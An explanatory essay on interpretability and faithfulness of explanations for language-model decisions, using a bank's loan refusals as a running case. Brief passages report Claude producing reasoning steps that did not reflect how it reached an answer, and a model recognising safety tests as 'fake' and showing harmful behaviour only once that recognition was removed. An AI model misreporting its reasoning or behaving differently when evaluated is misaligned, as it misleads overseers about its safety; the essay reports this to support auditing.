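If a feature for overdrafts has an activity of 4 and its link to a feature for credit risk has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the credit risk feature's input. All the contributions to a feature add up to its total input, but only because the researchers fix the attention weights.

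Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Software removes the least influential parts, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. That can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so a researcher groups similar features by hand to make the diagram readable.

Everything so far describes the stand-in. To test the graph, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

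### A diagnosis the model didn't state

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, as in the bank's case, the model reads a short file and draws a conclusion from it. The file describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which one other symptom to check for, the model answers "visual disturbances". Its other leading candidate is protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentions.

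In the graph, features for the pregnancy and the symptoms contribute to a group of features that respond to preeclampsia in other texts. Pregnancy contributes most, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia group then activates features for other symptoms of the condition, including the two likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, the main alternative diagnosis, are also active.

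The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the real model. The features for its symptoms became less active, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the alternative diagnosis. This is good evidence that the model had made an unstated diagnosis and that this led to the question. It also supports the model's self-explanation, which named preeclampsia. But the ranking of pregnancy above blood pressure comes from the graph alone, and suppressing the diagnosis doesn't test it. One could test it without access to the weights by changing the patient's blood pressure to normal in the prompt and running the model again.

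A model's stated reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its answer. In a maths example summarised in Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude started from the number the calculation was supposed to reach and then produced steps that led there. Someone reading only the steps would have thought Claude had used them to find the answer.

The interventions are fairly blunt, however. The researchers change whole groups of features at once, often push them well outside their normal range, and typically choose the layer where the effect is largest. A changed answer shows that the features can affect the output, but not how much they contributed when the model ran normally. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues used the graph to estimate how much one feature influences another, and compared the estimates with the effect of switching the first feature off.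 The rank correlation was 0.72. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers after the change and much worse many layers later.

### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model computed. In one less successful example, the model read about a tired, breathless man with swollen ankles and suggested asking about chest pain. Features for a heart attack and related conditions raised the probability of that answer, but the listed symptoms contributed little to those features. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another.

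Fixing the attention weights causes one of the largest gaps, because the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A bank that asks for "approve" or "refuse" in a form field is also asking the model to choose from a list, so a graph for "refuse" might show little more than the model copying the word from its instructions.

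Error nodes can hide the important steps too. When someone wrote a request for malware in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from. Graphs also omit inactive features, so if the payslip suppressed a feature that would otherwise have led to refusal, that feature wouldn't appear unless an analyst already knew to add it.

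The labels are also less certain than they look in a diagram. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" but found no feature that was active in all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts. For two-digit addition, they could check each feature against all 10,000 possible sums, and they found that they had mislabelled several when they relied on text examples alone. Nobody can list every possible case of irregular income, so a wrong label there would be much harder to catch.

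Each graph covers one token in the response to one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, and more time for interventions. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for making these graphs on open-weight models, described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. Outsiders can now do this work too, though they still need the training and time.

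### Turning internal states into words

A quicker approach is to translate the model's internal state into words. An early version, the logit lens, applies the model's final step directly to the vector from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. It works poorly in early layers, which represent information differently from the last layer.

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a refinement called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a slight change to the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ would alter the final vectors at that position and all later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$. The lens is then

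$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into scores for tokens, and "norm" is a rescaling step. The output is a ranked list of words that this internal state tends to make the model write, now or later, averaged over many contexts. Most of these words need not appear in the actual output.

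For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate fact, the same kind of swap made the new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. So the listed words often represent a step the model uses.

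The researchers compare these representations to a global workspace. In this theory from neuroscience, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, and the rest of its activity goes on without our awareness. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Their finding that the same information can matter in one task and not in another is more useful for explaining an output. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal state. In another test, they swapped the number of characters in a line.

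| Task | Is the word or number in the J-lens list? | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | None, the text stays Spanish |
| State the length of a line | Yes | 46 becomes 65 |
| Continue text with lines of that length | No | None, the line breaks stay the same |

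When the model continued the Spanish passage, "Spanish" was on the list, but changing it made no difference. When it continued the text with lines of even length, it must have used the line length in some form, but no number was on the list. A compliance officer who finds a word for the applicant's neighbourhood on the list therefore can't conclude that it affected the recommendation until someone changes it and reruns the model. The neighbourhood may have mattered even if no word for it is on the list.

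The lens could easily miss a factor in a lending decision. What it captures accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Removing the most active words nearly eliminated the model's ability to answer two-step questions, but hardly affected its performance on multiple-choice tests or its ability to judge whether a text was positive or negative. Recommending "approve" or "refuse" may be closer to those last two tasks. The basic lens also covers only single-token concepts, which leaves out "debt-to-income ratio".

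Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but other groups would have to repeat the larger experiments before we could rely on the success rates for other models.

### Models built to be interpretable

The methods so far look for structure in a model that developers trained only to perform well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability should come first. It notes that dictionary learning can produce different features when rerun with a different random seed, and that a classifier may detect a concept in the activations even if the model never uses it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues work for Guide Labs, which sells the alternative they propose, so they have a commercial interest in these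 criticisms. But Ameisen and colleagues also concede that their own features may not follow the model's real mechanism.

The alternative is a language model called Steerling-8B, whose last stage has to work through named concepts. Its developers first used another language model to tag 44 million short passages, and grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts. In Steerling-8B, a concept layer sits between the transformer and the final scores, so that the score $\ell_y$ for a token $y$ is a sum:

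$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is a remainder that no concept accounts for. Extra terms in the training objective keep the concepts close to their labels and discourage the model from putting everything in the remainder.

Suppose a model like this can output only "refuse" or "approve", and the score for "refuse" is higher by 1.8. Overdrafts contribute 1.2 to that difference, existing debt 0.8, stable employment −0.5 and everything else 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the probability of refusal is 86%. If an engineer sets the overdraft contribution to zero, the difference falls to 0.6 and the probability to 65%. The prediction is exact for this edit because the model calculates its scores by adding these contributions.

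The guarantee covers only the final sum, not how the transformer classified the file as being about overdrafts. If the applicant had had no overdrafts, the transformer's input would have been different, and the other contributions might have changed too. A concept's label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Similarly, a concept labelled "irregular income" could carry information about postcodes, and the sum would still be exact.

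Steerling-8B also differs from most language models in its training, which hides some of the tokens in a text and has the model fill them in. Because the model has seen many inputs with missing parts, hiding a word is a more reasonable way to measure that word's importance. Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages whose internal representations resemble that of an output, but its developers say this shows only that the passages are similar to the output, not that they influenced it.

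The model has 8 billion parameters, and its initial training used 1.2 trillion tokens, followed by another 150 billion with more code and maths. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That gap reflects both the concept layer and the smaller amount of training. The team also compared smaller models with and without the layer at equal computation, which is a better guide to the layer's effect. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow as computation increased a thousandfold. This is encouraging, although the figures are the company's own, and its claims about much larger models are extrapolations.

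### Finding faults and checking models

Internal methods are already useful for investigating failures. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a famous one that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues had found that features for "can't answer" are active by default, and that features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. Karpathy's name activated some of these "known" features, although the model evidently couldn't name his papers correctly. When the researchers suppressed these "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. This suggests that a familiar name can lead the model to answer even when it can't do so correctly. An engineer could check for this fault by asking about hundreds of other names, without looking inside the model.

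Providers can also use these methods to audit a model before release. During safety tests, the J-lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these representations, the model could show harmful behaviour that it had not shown before. A provider that relied only on the model's answers would have overestimated its safety. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that their own method would very likely miss some computation that matters for safety, so an audit that finds no problems is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

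A loan applicant needs a different kind of explanation. If a bank refused 1,000 people a month, producing one graph per refusal would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours of expert time, and at the success rate Lindsey and colleagues report, about 750 of the graphs would not give a satisfying account. A real loan file is also much longer than the prompts in these examples. The reasons for a refusal build up over a page of the model's own text, whereas each graph explains one token.

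Even a successful graph would be hard to use in a letter to the applicant. Suppose it shows that a group of features labelled "irregular income" led to the refusal, and that suppressing them changes the recommendation. The applicant would still need to know which payslips activated those features and how steady her income would have to be for approval, and the bank would have to test changes to her file to find out. The bank also couldn't assure her that her postcode played no part just because no postcode feature appeared in the graph. The postcode's influence could have been in an error node, in the attention weights, or in a feature whose label seemed to be about income.

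## How can a convincing explanation be wrong about the cause?

Any explanation of why a model refused a loan implies a prediction. If overdrafts were the main reason, the model should refuse less often when they are removed from the input. A loan officer can't tell from the wording of the explanation whether that prediction would hold, so researchers test it by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the results.

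### Removing or keeping the important parts

Suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.8, and an attribution method gives its highest scores to two sentences about overdrafts. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when we remove the top-scoring parts. Sufficiency is the drop when we keep only those parts. With $x$ for the whole file and $r$ for the top-scoring parts,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus r}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

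Suppose the model gives its output a probability of 0.8, and the explanation cites two sentences from the input. If the probability falls to 0.3 when those sentences are removed, comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.5. If the probability is 0.7 when only those sentences are kept, sufficiency is 0.1. A good explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. The two measures detect different mistakes. For example, when the credit report and the bank statement show the same unpaid loan, an explanation that mentions only the report does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness.

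Both results depend on how many parts we count as important. A deletion curve avoids that choice by plotting the probability after each removal as we delete the parts one at a time, highest score first. If the probability starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with one method's order, but to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 with another's, the first method ranked the influential parts higher. Researchers usually summarise the curve by the area under it, and compare it with the curve for a random order, because deleting almost anything from a file changes the output somewhat.

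A deletion curve tests only the order of the scores. To test their sizes, we have to use them to predict the effect of a particular change, then make the change and measure the error.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

All these tests share a flaw. A loan file with half its words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, so its response may be a poor guide to how it handles complete files. A drop of 0.5 could mean that the overdrafts mattered or that the remaining text no longer made sense.

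In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a gentler test than deleting the top-scoring words. It blanks each word's vector at random, so that a word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying, and then measures how much the next-token probabilities change. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that this test is flawed too, because a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text, which makes the output change less and the method appear more faithful.

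On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most real methods kept about 20 or fewer. The random scores ranked second on the test's version of sufficiency, behind the researchers' own method, which kept 62 words.

Their remedy is to make every method keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. They raise each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

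where $m$ is the number of words. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.2. With $\alpha$ at about 0.42, the second set becomes 0.61, 0.51 and 0.38, which also averages 0.5. The order hasn't changed, and the comparison is now fair. The researchers repeat it for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95.

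After this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both of the main models tested, as they should. On comprehensiveness, however, random scores still beat or matched three of the eight real methods on each model, averaged over five datasets. Either those methods are poor at finding the words that matter, or the test is still poor at measuring whether they do. Huang and Chan acknowledge that text with blanked vectors may still differ from anything a model normally reads, and their correction doesn't address that.

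A bank testing its own files can improve on blanking the March statement by replacing it with one from a month without overdrafts, which is the kind of document the model normally reads. Someone has to prepare the replacement and make sure it doesn't contradict the rest of the file, and the result applies only to that replacement.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues, whose concept-based language model appeared in the last section, reduce faithfulness to two conditions. The first is agreement, which requires the explanation to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted change in the model's score and $\Delta$ the actual change, then

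$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

for a tolerance $\xi$ that the analyst sets. The second is validity, which requires the intervention to be of a kind that the model met in training.

An explanation can fail either condition separately. A gradient can fail on agreement because it measures the effect of a tiny change and may badly mispredict what another £15,000 of income would do. SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, often fails on validity because it replaces words with blanks the model never saw in training. A chain of thought can also fail on agreement, as the hint experiments showed.

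The conditions are useful for any model, including one that wasn't designed to meet them. Agreement is fairly easy to check, though the tester must decide in advance how much error is acceptable. Validity is harder for customers of a closed model to check because they don't know what the training data contained, but a realistic payslip is much more likely to be a valid input than a blank page.

### Explanations that survive a scrambled model

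A faithful explanation should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to the classification. The researchers replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map each time. A model with random weights can't recognise a bird, so if the map still outlines the bird, it isn't showing what the trained model learned.

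Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, when the network's layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the scores' signs were scrambled, so their correlation with the original scores fell to about zero. Anyone judging by eye would have missed this change, because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which kept the bird in the picture visible.

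In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data, so the model could only memorise each picture's label. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit, although the digit's shape was no longer related to its label.

However, whether a method passes the test depends partly on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed on these as well. Failing the test therefore shows only that a method can produce explanations that don't depend on the model on some data, and passing it rules out only one kind of error.

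The same test can be applied to language models, but the list of methods that failed it doesn't carry over, because text has no edges to trace. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study of sparse autoencoders, a common form of dictionary learning, by Korznikov and others. Randomised versions matched fully trained ones on two standard measures, including one based on editing the features. A good result on those measures is therefore weak evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned.

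A bank can't scramble the weights of a closed model, but it can run a similar test on the model's self-explanations. It could give an unrelated model the same file and recommendation and ask for the reasons. If both models give the same reasons, the bank has learned which reasons usually appear in refusal letters for such a file, but little about its own model.

### Two models, one score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the most general negative result. It covers methods that are complete and linear, two properties that their designers considered strengths. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the output from a baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's contribution. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients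 have both properties.

Suppose income is the only feature, the applicant earns £30,000 and the baseline is zero. Consider the probability of approval in three models:

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| £29,000 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| £30,000 (applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| £31,000 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Score for income | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.30 |

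Completeness requires the score to equal the output at £30,000 minus the output at zero. Models A and B therefore get the same score, although a raise would help the applicant with A and hurt her with B. Models A and C give her the same output at any income near her own, yet their scores have opposite signs because their outputs differ at zero income, which is irrelevant to her case.

The proof generalises this table. Whatever the model does near the applicant's income, we can keep that behaviour and still produce any score we choose by changing the model's curve further away, where the baseline is. Linearity extends this to many features, because in a model that adds up separate contributions, the other features can't affect the score for income. With SHAP, the baseline is often the training data, so her score can depend on how the model treats thousands of other applicants.

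The theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around its actual value, with some of the baseline lying outside that range. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off, and most neural networks are. Now take any rule for deciding from the scores whether a model is like A or like B. Its sensitivity is the rate at which it is sure to recognise one type, whichever model of that type it meets, and its specificity is the same guarantee for the other type. Then

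$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If a rule is guaranteed to recognise the first type at least 80% of the time, its guaranteed rate for the second type can be no higher than 20%. Tossing a weighted coin and ignoring the scores would give the same guarantees.

This result is a worst case over all possible models, including many that training would never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained real networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

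People draw conclusions that the theorem rules out. The researchers quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. A score can also be near zero when the output depends strongly on the feature but happens to be the same at the baseline.

These experiments tested numerical features, mostly in classifiers. The argument also applies to Integrated Gradients on the vectors that represent words in a language model, because those vectors can vary continuously. It doesn't cover a document that is either present or absent, because its assumptions exclude features with only two values. Still, the three ways of combining two documents showed that deleting a document can have quite different effects even when its Shapley value is the same.

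Nguyen points out that the theorem also doesn't apply to Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, because the scores there don't add up as completeness requires. This doesn't guarantee that the scores are useful. But he found only a weak correlation (−0.26) between how far the scores were from adding up and how well the rankings did in deletion tests, which suggests that whether scores add up is a poor guide to whether they are useful.

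*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for methods that score features in groups, which supports treating all the passages about the same unpaid loan as one item.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead defining the exact question and running the model until it is answered, which can take many runs. In their example, a test of whether small changes to any of ten pixels affect the output needs roughly 20,000 runs to detect a real effect more than 90% of the time. An applicant's question is usually much narrower. To learn whether an income of £45,000 would have changed the result, the bank needs to run the model at only two incomes.

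### Disagreement between methods, and agreement

Practitioners who check an explanation by comparing several methods often find that the methods disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had received two explanations of the same loan denial. A bankruptcy counted towards the denial in the first explanation and against it in the second.

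The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. They paid little attention to the scores themselves, which different methods put on different scales. The researchers based their measures on these concerns. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share three features score 0.6. By such measures, six popular methods often disagreed on four datasets and several types of model.

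The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know. These were mostly explanations of predictive models, but explanations of language models also conflict. LIME and attention rollout rarely picked the same facts as most important.

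Agreement between explanation methods isn't a reliable sign that they have found the cause. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that different methods give similar explanations of it, so the developer can control how much the methods disagree. Methods can also agree because they share an assumption, and if it is false, they will all be wrong.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) describe a similar case in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a film review is positive from features inside GPT-2 Small as it processes the review. They used SHAP to score 116 features by their contribution to the probe's prediction. They then strengthened each feature in GPT-2 Small and measured how far the model's next-word prediction shifted between "wonderful" and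 "awful".

The rank correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP score and the size of its measured effect was 0.256. For direction (whether the feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful"), it was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. A more flexible probe gave similar results. With that probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another quite well, at 0.42 to 0.80, which would have reassured someone who compared only the three methods, but none of them predicted direction.

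Another test used 100 pairs of sentences that differed in a known way. When the researchers added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP correctly distinguished changed features from unchanged ones about 79% of the time. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. If the same is true of loan files, SHAP will be worse at explaining a refusal caused by something missing, such as a payslip, than one caused by something present.

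These figures come from one layer of one small, old model and one simple task. The weak correlation for size also did not replicate when the researchers repeated the test on small random samples of features. We can't attribute all of the error to SHAP either, because SHAP explained the probe, while the effects were measured on the language model, which may rely on different features. Analysts who use a probe to explain a model run the same risk. The result for direction is still worrying for a bank. Telling an applicant that her short employment history counted against her, when it counted in her favour, is worse than not mentioning it.

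### Explanations from an interested party

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers a provider who cares less about giving the right explanation than about giving one that neither the affected person nor an examiner can contest. Earlier research had shown how to manipulate LIME and SHAP, but the paper argues that the provider doesn't need to. There is no single true explanation to compare with, and the methods allow so many choices that the provider can probably get a convenient explanation without tampering with any of them.

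For example, a bank could compute five sets of attribution scores for each refusal and send the applicant the one that leaves out her postcode. All five would be genuine outputs of published software. The paper is about classifiers, but the problem is probably worse for generative models, because explaining them also involves the choices in Nguyen's attribution contract, such as whether the model's own words can receive a score. Self-explanations are even easier to select, because the bank could ask the model for ten sets of reasons and keep the one least likely to lead to an appeal.

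Publishing the attribution method in advance removes some of the bank's freedom to choose between methods. A better protection is for an examiner to choose files, change details such as the postcode, and run the model herself, because the bank can't choose how many applications the model then refuses.

### Measuring the error for one question

An imperfect explanation of a language model can still be useful, as approximations are in engineering, if the people using it know roughly how large the error is. For example, a method that includes a real cause among its top three items 80% of the time is a good way to choose which pages a loan officer reads first, but it would be a poor basis for a letter that gives a single reason.

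If the bank does want to give one main reason in each letter, it could take 200 refused files at random, replace the item each letter gives as the reason with an unproblematic one, and count refusals for each file in 100 runs before the change and 100 after. If the refusal rate falls by at least 20 percentage points in 170 of the files, the stated reason made a real difference about 85% of the time, with a margin of error of about five points. The bank should also replace an item chosen at random from the rest of each file. If refusals fell just as much in 80% of those cases, the reasons in the letters would be hardly better than reasons chosen at random.

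The full test takes 60,000 runs, or 300 per file. That is too many for one applicant, but reasonable as a one-off check of a system that will write thousands of letters. The test shows how often the stated reason contributed to the refusal. It doesn't show that the reason was the most important one or that the letter left nothing out, so the compliance officer still needs to test postcodes separately across thousands of files.

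A validation report should let someone outside the team repeat such a test and understand what the result covers. For the refusal letters, the report would need at least the following:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The question | Would refusal become less likely if the stated reason no longer applied? |
| The output and its measure | Refusals in 100 newly written assessments of the same file |
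| The explanation method | The instructions for generating the reasons, fixed before the test |
| The intervention | Realistic replacement documents, with a note of who checked them |
| The sample | 200 refused files drawn at random, with results for different kinds of applicant |
| The error | 15% of stated reasons made no clear difference; errors of direction listed separately |
| The comparison | The same test on randomly chosen items, and on reasons from an unrelated model |
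| Known gaps | Factors that the letters never mention |
| The version | The exact model, prompt and retrieval settings |

The first three entries cover most of what Nguyen's contract requires, and the bank should write them before it sees any results. Otherwise it can try several questions and report only the one with the smallest error.

The last entry matters because an explanation applies only to the model it was made for. Madsen and colleagues cite research showing that two models with the same accuracy can produce contradictory explanations of the same case. When the provider replaces the model, the reasons behind the recommendations may change even if the recommendations hardly do. The bank therefore has to run the test again, even if its accuracy figures have not changed.

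## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

To find out whether an explanation helps, we have to look at what its readers do with it. Even if the bank's tests show that the reasons in its letters usually did affect the recommendation, a loan officer may accept a bad recommendation because the reasons sound sensible, and an applicant may not notice that the letter gives the wrong salary.

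### What each reader has to do

| Reader | Task | Useful form of explanation | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Fix a fault | Attribution scores, internal features, reruns on altered files | The repair removes the fault on new files |
| Loan officer | Accept or override a recommendation | A few reasons, each linked to a page in the file, with doubtful points marked | She accepts right recommendations and overrides wrong ones |
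| Applicant | Understand and contest the decision | The main reasons, the figures behind them, and what would change the result | She spots a wrong figure and knows what to change |
| Auditor or supervisor | Check compliance | Stored inputs, a validation report, results for different groups | She can repeat the tests and find a breach |
| Senior manager | Accept the risk | Error rates, known gaps and who would be harmed | She can say what risk she accepted and when to stop the system |

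An engineer can work with a list of scores because she will test any suspicion it raises, but most other readers can't use scores this way. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) argues that numerical scores often fail to connect the facts of a case to the decision in a way that a broad audience can act on. A language model could turn the scores into prose, but *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) recommends that the model work from auditable attribution rankings rather than replace them.

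An applicant may also need more than one kind of explanation, because someone who sees only that income was important can't tell how much a raise would help. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which studies how laypeople misread explanations of credit decisions, uses three kinds: the importance of each feature, the changes that would alter the result, and a curve of how the score varies with a single feature.

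Most experiments have studied people in the loan officer's position, because researchers can easily score a decision to accept or override.

### More agreement without better decisions

Explanations are supposed to give the people who receive them "appropriate trust", so that they follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test.

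The study used examples chosen so that the AI was about as accurate as people. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions, but most used an AI so accurate that people would have done better by copying its answers. In one earlier study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87%.

On the beer reviews, people working alone averaged 82% accuracy and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted reached 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people agree with it more, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

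For the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the answer was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, so they may have learned to be suspicious.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people skip checking an AI's answer when checking takes as much effort as doing the task themselves. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

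On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. It reduced such mistakes on the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide and took much longer to solve than a line takes to trace. When people got the same route as written directions ("left, up, right"), they accepted wrong exits about as often as with no explanation. When the part of the route beyond the wall was blue, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced mistakes.

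This is good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but with these explanations every error was visible, which is unusual. A language model can give a false reason that looks just like a true one. In a loan file, the nearest equivalent to these explanations is a specific figure with a link to its source. If an assessment lists debt repayments as 48% of the applicant's income, a loan officer can check the figure against the payslip and the statement in a minute. To check a claim that the applicant's income is irregular, the officer may have to read six months of statements, and then the explanation has saved little work.

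For a loan officer, it matters more that a reason is true than that it caused the recommendation.

### Longer answers and doubtful ones

Language models usually explain their answers at length without being asked. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and then estimate the probability that its answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

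Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, guessing identifies the right one half the time. The participants' estimates gave the right answer the higher probability in about 60% of such pairs, and the models' token probabilities did so in 75% to 78%. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that didn't reach the participants.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with answers accompanied only by a statement such as "I am somewhat sure". People did respond to such statements. When the analysis included only ratings for which the wording matched the model's probability, participants' estimates were more accurate.

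Their own answers did not improve, however, because knowing an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one. A loan officer is in a stronger position, since she can reread the file or ask a colleague. If the provider doesn't supply token probabilities, the bank could tell her how often repeated runs gave the same recommendation.

### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from Theta, a fictional model that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

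| Participants saw | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

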